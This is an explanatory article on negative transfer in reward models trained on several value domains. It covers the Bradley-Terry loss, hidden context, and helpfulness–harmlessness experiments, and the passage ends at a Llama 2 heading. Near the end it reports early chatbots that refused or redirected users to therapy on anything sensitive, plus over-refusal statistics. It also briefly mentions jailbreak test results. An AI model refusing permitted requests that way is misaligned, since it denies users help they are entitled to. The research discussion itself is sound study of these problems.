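# Negative transfer between value domains in a single reward model

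## Reward models, value domains and what counts as negative transfer

A reward model scores answers to prompts. Developers train it to agree with recorded preferences, usually people's, and then use its scores to train another AI system, typically a chatbot, to give answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because people want several things from a chatbot, the preferences cover different kinds of judgement, such as which reply is more helpful, which is less harmful, which proof is correct and which program runs. Developers often train a single reward model on all of these preferences.

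A reward model trained on data from every domain may judge a domain such as code less well than a model trained on code alone. Machine-learning researchers call this negative transfer. They call it positive transfer when data from other domains makes the model a better judge of code. Published experiments report both, partly because they make different comparisons.

### How preferences become a score

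Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected such pairs. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. On the helpfulness task, they picked the more helpful reply. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the other reply counts as the preferred one. In mathematics and code, developers can often do without crowdworkers because they can check responses against a known answer or a set of unit tests.

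To make the reward model, a builder usually copies an existing language model and swaps its last layers, which predict the next word, for a linear layer with a single number as output. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, give this as the common design. The model processes the prompt with answer A and outputs a score r(A), then does the same for answer B. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a probability:

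P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−Δ)], where Δ = r(A) − r(B)

Training adjusts the model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For one pair, with Δ now meaning the preferred answer's score minus the other's, the Bradley-Terry loss is

loss = −ln P = ln[1 + exp(−Δ)]

If the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.368, so the probability is 1/1.368, or 73%, and the loss is ln 1.368, or 0.313. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.693. If the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, with a gap of −1, the loss is 1.313.

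The formula uses only the gap between the two answers' scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A score of 4 for a proof and 2 for a poem therefore does not mean that the proof is better. The usual test of a reward model, accuracy, also ignores the size of the gap. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score.

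Accuracy on human preferences has a ceiling well below 100% because people disagree. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, and Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for older preference test sets between 60 and 70%. A difference of three points can therefore be a sizeable part of the most a model could improve on guessing.

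### Judges that write before they decide

A scalar reward model outputs only a number, while a generative judge writes a critique before its verdict. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses generative judges that read the prompt and both answers together, write a text that checks or compares the answers, and end by naming the better one. These judges do not score each answer, so there is no score gap and the Bradley-Terry loss does not apply. *RM-OPD* instead trains the judge with reinforcement learning. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, and each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the recorded label and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for bad formatting. Apart from formatting, the quality of the critique does not affect the reward.

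Written critiques take a lot of compute to generate. In one configuration, the average judgement was 4,395 tokens (word fragments) long, while a scalar model needs only one number per answer. But accuracy works for both designs, because a verdict on a pair is right or wrong in the same way as an ordering of two scores. Any definition of transfer based on accuracy therefore works for both too.

### Domains, specialists and the case for one model

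A value domain is a set of preference data that people or programs judged by one standard, such as harmlessness, or that concerns one kind of task, such as code. Su and colleagues use three: mathematics (25,000 pairs), code (24,201) and safety (24,885). Under their written criteria, a mathematics judge should check derivations, a code judge whether the program works, and a safety judge whether an answer assists harm or refuses a harmless request. The builder of a reward model chooses how to divide the domains. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, count mathematics tests under helpfulness, which would merge Su and colleagues' mathematics and code domains.

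A specialist is a reward model trained on data from a single value domain. A unified reward model is trained on data from several domains and shares most or all of its parameters across them.

The most obvious reason to want a unified reward model is that it saves memory. Five specialists take five times the memory of one model of the same size. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) treats fixed limits on parameters and response time at inference as normal in industry. A unified model also provides the single reward per answer that reinforcement learning needs. With specialists, somebody has to build a router that sends each prompt to the right one, or decide how many points from the harmlessness model outweigh a point from the code model. In a unified model, the learned parameters determine this implicitly, whether well or badly.

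A prompt can also belong to more than one domain. A request for a script that tries a list of passwords against a login page concerns both code and safety. Su and colleagues, who route each prompt to one expert by the label of its dataset, acknowledge that a single expert may miss important criteria on such prompts. Many developers also hope that a reward model trained on many domains will do better on tasks for which nobody collected preferences.

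### Transfer, and the baseline behind it

For a value domain k, the definition is a subtraction:

transfer(k) = held-out accuracy of the joint model on k − held-out accuracy of the specialist on k

Held-out pairs are pairs that neither model trained on. A negative difference is negative transfer. The subtraction gives one number per domain, so a joint model can show negative transfer in code and positive transfer in mathematics. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) uses the same subtraction for neural networks in general.

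The term "specialist" is ambiguous, because many different specialists can be trained on the same domain. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) therefore requires both sides of the comparison to use the same learning algorithm, once with the other domain's data and once without. If the joint model is instead compared with the best known method for the single domain and does worse, the cause may be the difference in method rather than the other domain's data.

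Even when the algorithm is fixed, each side of the comparison can still get different amounts of data and computation. This table uses invented figures to illustrate the effect.

| Model (invented figures) | Training pairs | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 10,000 from A | 72 | – |
| Specialist in B | 10,000 from B | – | 68 |
| Large joint model | 10,000 from A and 10,000 from B | 70 | 71 |
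| Small joint model | 5,000 from A and 5,000 from B | 67 | 66 |

If the rule is equal data per domain, the large joint model is the right comparison, since its training data includes everything each specialist was trained on. Transfer is then −2 for A and +3 for B. If the rule is equal total data, the small joint model is the right comparison, and transfer is −5 for A and −2 for B. Changing the rule turns a clear gain for B into a loss, even though the domains themselves are the same.

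Equal data per domain suits a builder who already has both datasets and is deciding whether to pool them, while equal total data suits one who can pay for 10,000 labels and must decide how to divide them. Holding the total equal can exaggerate interference, though, because the small joint model saw only half as many pairs from each domain, and a specialist trained on 5,000 pairs would presumably also have scored below 72 or 68. Bai and colleagues held the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Su and colleagues, and Tanwar and Atanasova, gave the joint model all the specialists' data.

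Equal compute is harder to define. If training compute grows with the number of pairs a model processes, the large joint model uses as much as both specialists together and twice as much as either. A strict comparison would let each specialist process 20,000 pairs too, by training on its own 10,000 twice. The second pass could well help, since Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that more than one pass over the data can improve a reward model, although the accepted practice is to stop after one. If it raised the invented specialists' scores to 73 and 70, the large joint model's transfer would become −3 and +1.

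For a builder concerned with running costs, the size of the models being compared matters more than the length of training. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) show how much size can affect the comparison in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, using networks that estimate depth, edges and similar properties of photographs. In their experiments with a small network, a joint network for four tasks had a total loss 10.69% worse, on average, than four single-task networks of the same size. Its loss was 4.86% better than that of four networks each a quarter of its size, which together take as much compute to run as the joint one. These percentages come from vision tasks and aren't evidence about reward models, but changing the size of the single-task networks can reverse the result in any field.

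Among generative judges, whether transfer is negative can depend on the baseline. Su and colleagues' mathematics specialist averaged 86.91% over four sets of mathematics questions, while their joint model for mathematics and code averaged 84.71%, so transfer to mathematics was −2.20 points. But they also trained a model with the joint recipe on mathematics data alone, and it averaged 83.87%. Against that baseline, adding code raised mathematics accuracy by 0.84 points.

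The two mathematics-only runs ended 3.04 points apart although neither was trained on code, so interference between domains cannot explain the gap. The cause must be something else, such as the length of training, its settings or chance, and Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid mistaking such effects for interference. When Su and colleagues also added safety data, accuracy in mathematics fell to 81.76%. Because this is below both baselines, the conclusion that adding safety data hurt mathematics is much safer than the one about code.

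The amount of data from a model's own domain also affects whether transfer is negative. Wang and colleagues point out that a model with very little of this data is weak, so almost any extra data will improve it. When the model has plenty, even a slightly different source can do harm. The same two domains could show positive transfer at 1,000 pairs and negative transfer at 100,000, so a claim that they "interfere" should include the dataset size.

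### Small differences and averages

Many reported transfers are only a point or two, which could be chance when test sets are small. One of the four mathematics sets in Su and colleagues' average, from the JudgeBench benchmark, has 90 questions. Three more correct verdicts there would raise the average by 0.83 points, about the whole gain from adding code. Chance still matters on larger tests. If two models judge the same 1,000 pairs and exactly one of them is right on 200, the difference in their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the invented −2 for domain A could easily be luck. Training adds further randomness, which is why Tanwar and Atanasova repeated each run with three random seeds.

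An average can hide both positive and negative transfer. *Visual-ERM* (2026) compares a reward model trained on charts, tables and vector graphics with versions trained on only one of the three, and reports the best overall performance for the mixture and no obvious negative transfer. That overall result is relevant to someone who needs all three, but someone who needs only charts should look at the results for charts. An average can also hide differences within one domain. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained on mathematics with one trained on several domains, using 30 competition problems and 64 attempts at each. The multi-domain model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. Those models solve problems rather than judge answers, but a reward model's accuracy is also an average, so a transfer of zero may mean that the model corrected some mistakes and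 made as many new ones.

### Three measurements that look alike

Three different quantities appear in papers on reward models as a row of accuracies, and readers easily take one for another.

A reward model trained on one domain can score poorly on another even if training on both would cause no negative transfer. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, trained a small reward model on roleplay preferences and tested it on roleplay, casual chat and text creation. It scored 56.7%, 51.1% and 49.8%, where chance is 50%, so the roleplay preferences contained almost no information about the other two domains. Roleplay data still might not harm a model that also learns from chat, because a joint model sees both kinds of prompt and can apply a different standard to each. Training on one domain can also either raise or lower accuracy on others. When Su and colleagues trained their judge on mathematics alone, with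 the joint recipe, its accuracy rose from 62.93% to 68.57% in code and fell from 59.91% to 56.25% in safety.

Measuring transfer itself requires comparing a joint model with specialists, each on the specialist's own domain. Quan also ran this comparison, with equal data per domain. The model trained on all three domains scored 52.0% on roleplay, 51.5% on chat and 54.8% on text creation, while the specialists scored 56.7%, 54.3% and 58.1%. The differences are −4.7, −2.8 and −3.3 percentage points, so transfer was negative in every domain by the definition above. This is weak evidence about current systems, because the model was small and even the specialists scored only slightly above chance.

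Quan's specialists scored close to chance on each other's domains, which suggests that the domains were unrelated more than in conflict, yet joint training still hurt performance. Bai and colleagues found the reverse: their helpfulness and harmlessness specialists scored far below chance on each other's data, but models trained on a mixture learned both. Specialists' scores on foreign domains are therefore not a reliable way to predict negative transfer, and testing for it requires training the joint model.

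The remaining quantity is a joint model's accuracy on tasks that nobody trained on. No specialist exists for these tasks, so researchers have to compare the joint model with something else, such as the same model before training. On general chat questions, which were outside their three training domains, Su and colleagues' joint model scored 58.14%, slightly below the 59.43% it scored before training. *Omni-Reward* (2025), in contrast, found that training on a mix of text, image and video preferences generalized better across tasks than training on any one of them. A joint model may therefore be less accurate than every specialist in the specialists' own domains and still be the best available judge of a new task.

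Tanwar and Atanasova add their own measure, behavioural retention, which is the joint model's accuracy on the test items that at least one specialist gets right. Retention can be low without any negative transfer. For example, out of 100 test pairs from domain A, the specialist in A might get 72 right and the specialist in B might get 10 of the others. If the joint model also gets 72 right, including 66 of those 82, retention is 66/82, or about 80%, but transfer is zero. The measure compares the joint model with the combined successes of both specialists and ignores pairs that only the joint model gets right.

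Most of these figures come from a few public benchmarks. RewardBench tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher in chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. RewardBench 2 tests whether it scores the one right answer out of four highest, mostly on new human prompts, in areas that include factuality and precise instruction following. RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, using wrong answers that often differ only subtly from the right ones. It also varies length and formatting to test whether style affects scores more than substance does.

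A benchmark score is not quite the same as the held-out accuracy in the definition. Tanwar and Atanasova trained on Anthropic's crowdworker conversations but counted tests of mathematics and precise instruction following as helpfulness tasks. Their helpfulness specialist is not really specialized in those tasks, so the comparison partly reflects how the models handle unfamiliar tasks. Bai and colleagues tested on held-out pairs from the datasets they trained on, which separates negative transfer from unfamiliarity with the task but doesn't show how the model would do on prompts from other sources.

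## Contradictory preferences and compatible preferences that interfere

A joint model can do worse than a specialist for any of three reasons, each with its own remedy: the domains' labels contradict each other, the model is too small to learn both domains, or training fails to find a joint solution that the model could represent.

| Cause | Is there one scoring rule that suits both domains? | Possible remedy |
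|---|---|---|
| Contradictory labels | No | Add the missing information to the input, or keep separate scores |
| Too little capacity | Yes, but not in a network of this size | A larger network |
| Poor training | Yes, in this very network | More data, or different loss weights, data order or optimizer |

Contradictory labels produce negative transfer only when they come from different domains. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes annotators who chose differently between the same two robot movements, and annotators who later reversed their own choice. When disagreements like these fall inside one domain, a specialist model trained only on that domain also learns from them, so they lower both its score and the score of the single reward model it is compared with.

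### The argument from conflicting values

People sometimes argue that values conflict, so a single reward model must fail. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict.
2. Conflicting standards give opposite labels to the same prompt and answers.
3. No single score can agree with opposite labels.
4. So a joint model must be worse than a specialist in at least one domain.

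The first premise is hard to deny, and the third is arithmetic, since r(A) cannot be both above and below r(B). The second is the weak one. Suppose one user asks how to cut down a stop sign and another asks how to cut down a dead birch in the garden. For each prompt, one answer gives instructions and the other refuses. The harmlessness data prefers the refusal for the stop sign, and the helpfulness data prefers the instructions for the birch. A joint model has to satisfy

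r(stop sign, refusal) > r(stop sign, instructions)
r(birch, instructions) > r(birch, refusal)

The values conflict in some sense, but the labels are compatible because the two pairs contain four different inputs, and scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 satisfy both. The Bradley-Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so the pairs affect each other only through the model's shared parameters. A model that represents only whether an answer is a refusal will get one pair wrong, while a model that also represents whether the request is dangerous can get both right.

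In much real data, the labels for different values mostly concern different prompts. For example, Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations.

### What happens when the labels really are opposite

Now suppose two groups compare the same answers, A and B, to the same prompt. In group 1, 90% prefer A, and in group 2 only 10% do. If p is the share of all labels that favour A, the average Bradley-Terry loss at a gap of Δ = r(A) − r(B) is

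p ln[1 + exp(−Δ)] + (1 − p) ln[1 + exp(Δ)]

The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is the model's predicted probability of A minus p. The loss is therefore lowest when the prediction equals p, which happens at Δ = ln[p/(1 − p)].

| Training labels | Share preferring A | Best gap | Accuracy in group 1 | Accuracy in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 only | 90% | +2.197 | 90% | – |
| Group 2 only | 10% | −2.197 | – | 90% |
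| Equal mix | 50% | 0 | 50% (guessing) | 50% (guessing) |
| 2:1 mix | 63.3% | +0.547 | 90% | 10% |

With an equal mix, each group loses 40 points of accuracy. With a 2:1 mix, group 1 loses none and group 2 loses 80 points. More parameters or more labels in the same proportions would only bring the model closer to 0.547.

The model now fits Group 1's preferences less well, although accuracy doesn't show this. It gives A a probability of 63% when 90% of the group prefers A, and the group's average loss rises from 0.325 to 0.511. Training averaged the two groups' probabilities rather than their scores. A weighted average of their score gaps would have been 0.732.

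### Hidden context and the Borda count

One model could have learned both gaps if the input had named the group. The group is hidden context, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define in *Distributional Preference Learning* as anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. If a builder pools helpfulness and harmlessness labels without marking which is which, the standard that annotators applied is also hidden context.

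Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century Frenchman. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating another answer:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a beats b), summed over all answers b

Here n is the number of answers, and each probability is an average over the hidden context. The proof extends the zero-slope condition from two answers to many. Ignoring a small regularization term, the loss is lowest when the sum of each answer's predicted win rates equals the sum of its observed win rates. A higher score raises an answer's predicted win rate against every other answer, so the answer with the higher observed total must have the higher score.

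The model's ranking can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so it wins 70% of its comparisons on average. The model scores B above A, although most people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, it would score A higher.

The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give any answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states a version in which the rival answers can come from any distribution, but it still requires unlimited comparisons and a fully expressive model. If a prompt has only two answers, as is common in preference data, the Borda count reduces to a majority vote.

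A Borda ranking can also differ from a ranking by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot with mostly well-off users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model gives that information a low score, even though a minority badly needs it. Comparisons record which answer somebody prefers but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always use them to recover the ranking by average benefit. The two rankings agree if the hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to the value of every answer.

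The Borda result is more reassuring about compatible preferences. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers pairs that everyone would rank the same way, whatever the hidden context. If every group prefers A to B, then in every group A does at least as well as B against any third answer. A's Borda count is therefore higher, and the model orders the pair correctly. So under the theorem's assumptions, contradictions elsewhere in the data don't make the model misorder undisputed pairs. If a real joint model does worse on those pairs, the cause must be something the theorem assumes away, such as limited capacity, limited data or imperfect training.

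In practice it is hard to tell whether negative transfer comes from contradictory preferences or from compatible ones that interfere. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons and both together. The helpfulness-only model ranked 72.6% of held-out helpfulness pairs correctly and the combined model 68.2%, a transfer of −4.4 points. They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The combined model scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 25.1% of them, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness-only model. They attribute these results to hidden context. But a jailbreak prompt normally contains the harmful request, so a better model could perhaps have recognized it and rewarded the safe reply without giving up helpfulness elsewhere.

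They also built models that output a distribution of scores for each answer, and estimated how much of the variation the visible text explains. In one version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the two combined. A low share is a useful warning sign, but a model too weak to tell dangerous requests from innocent ones would presumably produce one too.

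### A bound for groups that the model cannot see

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive a minimum for the harm that pooling does to a group, and call the result an impossibility theorem. Their reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer. Let φ* be the weights that fit the pooled labels and φ_u the weights that fit group u alone. Then

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

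Here η is group u's share of the data, and D is the maximum length of a feature vector. ε measures how much further group u's preferences are from a reference group's than any other group's are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. The bound is larger for groups that are small or have unusual preferences.

The bound can also be very loose. In the 2:1 mix above, with a single feature equal to +1 for A and −1 for B, the bound for the smaller group is 0.13, while the true difference in weights is 1.37. Another theorem extends the bound to the chatbot that a developer trains on the pooled reward. Its proof squares the difference in weights, but the final formula does not square ε(1 − η), so the published bound is stronger than the proof supports.

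The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear reward with bounded features, pooled preferences that such a reward can fit, and one group that stands out from the rest. Most importantly, it assumes that the input doesn't identify the group. It therefore assumes the weak premise of the argument from conflicting values, and it doesn't apply to a model that can tell from the prompt which standard to use. *MiCRo* (2025) drops the single reward and models pooled preferences as a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one per subgroup, with weights that depend on context.

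Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a single reward model with 7 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users, one that wanted answers an elementary school student could easily understand and another that wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand.

| Ratio of users | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
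| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

If the two groups had given opposite labels to all the same test pairs, no single model could have averaged more than 50% accuracy across them. The model averaged 68.6% when the groups were equally represented, so their preferences must have been compatible on much of the data. Its accuracy on the smaller group's labels fell to 42% as that group's share shrank. Having less data may explain some of the fall, but a shortage of data alone would leave accuracy near 50%. The lower figure suggests that the model had learned the larger group's preferences.

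In a smaller experiment, 80% of the labels favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on the pooled reward produced long, positive reviews. Chakraborty and colleagues' own method, which keeps a separate reward for each group and always improves the result for the worst-off group, produced reviews that were both positive and short. Two groups can disagree about a particular pair of answers even when another answer would please both.

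### Five datasets and four model sizes

Extra parameters cannot reconcile contradictory labels, so if negative transfer shrinks as models grow, the cause is probably something else. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models of several sizes on five datasets. These were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, conversations with an open-source assistant (OASST1), answers based on web searches (WebGPT) and summaries. They resampled each dataset to about 40,000 training pairs and made one pass over the data. Subtracting the specialists' accuracies from the joint model's gives these transfers, in percentage points:

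| Model | Helpful | Harmless | OASST1 | WebGPT | Summaries | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | −2.8 | −4.5 | −2.3 | +0.3 | −5.1 | −2.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | −1.6 | −4.1 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.0 | −2.1 | +1.0 | +4.9 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.6 | +4.9 | −1.6 | +0.1 |

Most of the damage at 1.4B is gone at 7B, so contradictory labels probably didn't cause most of it. Bai and colleagues likewise found that larger models handled a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data better. However, the two larger models here belong to a different family with different pretraining, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of size. At 13B, four of the five transfers are negative again, but all four are under two points, on test sets of roughly 900 to 2,400 pairs, so they may be due to chance.

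Zeng and colleagues also averaged the five specialists' scores. At 7B, this average was right on only 54.2% of harmlessness pairs, which they interpreted as a sign of conflict between the preferences. But the joint model reached 72.7% on the same test, so here too the specialists' scores outside their own domains did not predict the result of joint training.

Increasing model size did not fix the joint models' calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Zeng and colleagues sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaged the differences between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. At 13B, the error was 0.028 for the specialists and 0.056 for the joint model. Contradictory labels could have this effect, since the 2:1 mix above made the model 63% confident where it was right 90% of the time for group 1. But Zeng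 and colleagues attribute the error to score gaps that are too large, whereas pooling made group 1's gap too small, so poor calibration does not prove that the labels are contradictory.

Their remedy, a training method called MORE, changes how much weight each dataset gets. Every batch contains the same number of pairs from each dataset. For each dataset, the method computes a gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce that dataset's loss fastest. It then weights the five losses to make the combined gradient as small as possible, using only the gradients for the model's last layer. In the 7B model, MORE cut the calibration error from 0.057 to 0.046 and barely changed average accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues used the rewards to choose training answers for a chatbot, GPT-4 rated the MORE version better in 45% of comparisons and the ordinary joint version better in 32%.

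The result from the smallest model is the most informative for separating the causes. At 1.4B, MORE raised accuracy on summaries from 57.5% to 62.2%, close to the specialist's 62.6%, with the same datasets and number of parameters. So neither contradictory labels nor a shortage of parameters had made 57.5% unavoidable. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on WebGPT and 0.9 on helpfulness, so some of the gain was a trade, but the average over all five datasets still rose by 0.7.

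### Stating the preference in the prompt

Preferences stop contradicting each other once the input includes whatever the labels depend on. "Explain inflation to a child" and "explain inflation to an economist" are different prompts, so a model can prefer opposite answers to them. *ComPO* (2024) compares reward models trained with and without the name of the Reddit community that the preferences came from. For some communities, including the name didn't help, perhaps because it was redundant.

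Someone still has to supply the context, or the model has to infer it. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) divides the total error into the error in inferring the context and the error in predicting the preference once the context is known. In the extreme case where the context states which response is preferred, prediction would be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as writing the answer.

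Current reward models make only partial use of preferences that the prompt conveys. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,097 items from chat, writing, reasoning and safety prompts. For each item, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote a new prompt for each answer, describing a situation in which that answer was the best of the four, and two paraphrases of each prompt. For an item that asks what armed robbery is, a terse, formal definition suits somebody preparing legal documents, while a long, chatty explanation suits a safety workshop with teenagers.

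Each answer is therefore the right choice for only one of the four prompts. A model that ignored the prompt and always gave the same four scores would pick the best answer 25% of the time and order 50% of pairs correctly. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, counting different ways of prompting the same language model separately. The highest best-of-four accuracy was 49.27%, and the highest accuracy on pairs was 69.97%. The best models use the prompt, but they still choose the wrong answer about half the time.

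A language model with 235 billion parameters, which ranked all four answers at once, scored 49.27%, barely above the 49.16% scored by a scalar reward model with 8 billion. The larger model gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the smaller one. Some of the errors may come from failing to infer what the user wants, since the prompts describe situations without naming a style.

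*RMGAP* does not measure negative transfer, because it includes no specialists and no joint models trained on prompts of this kind. Such training might raise the scores considerably. Language models wrote all the answers and all the tailored prompts, and the preferences concern only style. Zhou and Li removed refusals from the safety items, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can reward a refusal to one request and a detailed answer to another.

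## Helpfulness and harmlessness in one preference model

Researchers have studied helpfulness and harmlessness longer than any other pair of value domains. This work began in 2022, when Bai and colleagues trained reward models, which they call preference models, on different mixes of data from the two. They used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last.

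### Mixing and weighting the data

The main experiment held the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the mix from pure helpfulness to pure harmlessness. Models trained on only one domain scored far below chance on the other domain's test pairs, but in large models a small share of data from the missing domain fixed most of this. Their average accuracy over the two domains rose steeply as the mix moved away from either extreme, then stayed almost flat in between. Small models improved more gradually and had a more distinct best mix, so the proportions matter more when training a small model.

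Because the total amount of training data was fixed, the curves combine any interference between domains with the effect of having less data from the domain being tested. They don't show what would happen if a builder pooled two complete datasets.

Bai and colleagues also tried changing the weights instead of the mix. They had more helpfulness than harmlessness comparisons, so they multiplied the harmlessness loss by a factor λ:

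total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one.

To add a different skill, Bai and colleagues rewrote a public dataset of human preferences between summaries as conversations in which a user asks for a summary of an article and the assistant supplies one. Large models trained on both this data and the helpfulness and harmlessness data were as accurate on each as models trained on only one or the other. Bai and colleagues concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is fairly unusual. The equal accuracy may depend on model size, though, since Zeng and colleagues' smallest joint model was clearly worse on summaries than the model trained only on summaries.

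Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness also had a small effect on calibration. A model trained on helpfulness alone was very well calibrated, while the mixed model was slightly underconfident, meaning it ranked pairs correctly a little more often than its score gaps implied. Zeng and colleagues' joint models were overconfident.

### Classifying the request, then scoring the answer

Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed model may first work out which kind of request it has been given and then score the answer by the matching standard. A toy formula generalizes the example of the stop sign and the birch. Let c be 1 if an answer complies with the request and 0 if it refuses, and let d be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it is not. A helpfulness specialist sees few harmful requests, so it can do well with the rule r = c. A harmlessness specialist can do well with r = −c. Each rule fails on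 the other's data, but a joint model can use

r = c(1 − 2d)

which equals c for harmless requests and −c for harmful ones.

Joint training may still work even if each specialist scores below chance on the other domain. A specialist that gets 30% of the other domain's pairs right has learned a feature that matters there but applies it with the wrong sign. Reversing its preferences would give 70% accuracy, so the joint model only needs to learn when to reverse them. Specialists that score close to 50% on each other's domains, as Quan's did, have learned almost nothing that a joint model could reuse.

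The hypothesis also gives a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose the joint model recognizes the right standard for a share q of the requests in a domain. On those it is as accurate as the specialist, s. On the rest it applies the other domain's standard and gets a share f right. Then

transfer = qs + (1 − q)f − s = −(1 − q)(s − f)

With invented values of 72% for s and 32% for f, a model that recognizes 90% of requests loses 4 points, and one that recognizes 99% loses 0.4. If the other standard were less opposed, so that f was 60%, the model that recognizes 90% would lose only 1.2 points. The formula assumes that the requests a model misclassifies are otherwise typical and that joint training changes nothing else. It still accounts for both main findings. Large models would lose less because they recognize more requests, and summaries would cause little loss because a request for one is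 easy to recognize.

The weighting result is also consistent with this. If a model can't distinguish requests that call for different standards, opposing labels act on the same score gap, and the side with more total weight determines which response scores higher. With equal numbers of opposing labels, giving those that favour refusal a weight of 10 moves the best gap from 0 to ln 10, or about 2.3, in favour of refusal. If the model can distinguish the requests, each kind has its own gap and the weight has little effect.

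In another Anthropic experiment, Bai and colleagues measured how far each prompt's activations inside a network lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts. At best, a random prompt from the harmlessness data lay further away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and larger models did better. With ten harmful examples to learn from, this method reached 94% on the largest model and 86% on the smallest. Even a very small network therefore contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, though the distinction is clearer in a large one. That doesn't prove that a reward model uses this information to compute its score.

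### Data that rewarded refusal

Some of the tension came from how Anthropic collected its data. The reply a crowdworker picked became part of the conversation, and on the harmlessness task crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply. Helpfulness conversations therefore tended to improve from turn to turn, while harmlessness conversations got worse, and their later turns contained few good replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues write that models could learn from the data what not to do, but not what to do instead. To score well on harmful requests, a chatbot probably only had to recognize them and reply that it couldn't answer.

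Some of Anthropic's early chatbots gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they told users to seek therapy whenever the users expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores had not. The developers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They wanted a chatbot that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation".

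They recommended that others ask workers to pick the better reply, although in early trials workers who had to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful reply sometimes got confused and made errors. If the preferred replies to harmful requests were informative as well as safe, the two standards would have more in common, so f in the formula above would rise and each misclassified request would do less damage.

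Chatbots can still have this problem. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) describes training that kept more than 97.5% of a chatbot's responses safe, but over 30% of its responses to safety prompts got the lowest of five helpfulness scores. The proposed remedy, which resembles Anthropic's recommendation, is to generate several responses, discard the unsafe ones and use the one that a reward model scores highest as the preferred answer.

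### Llama 2's two reward models

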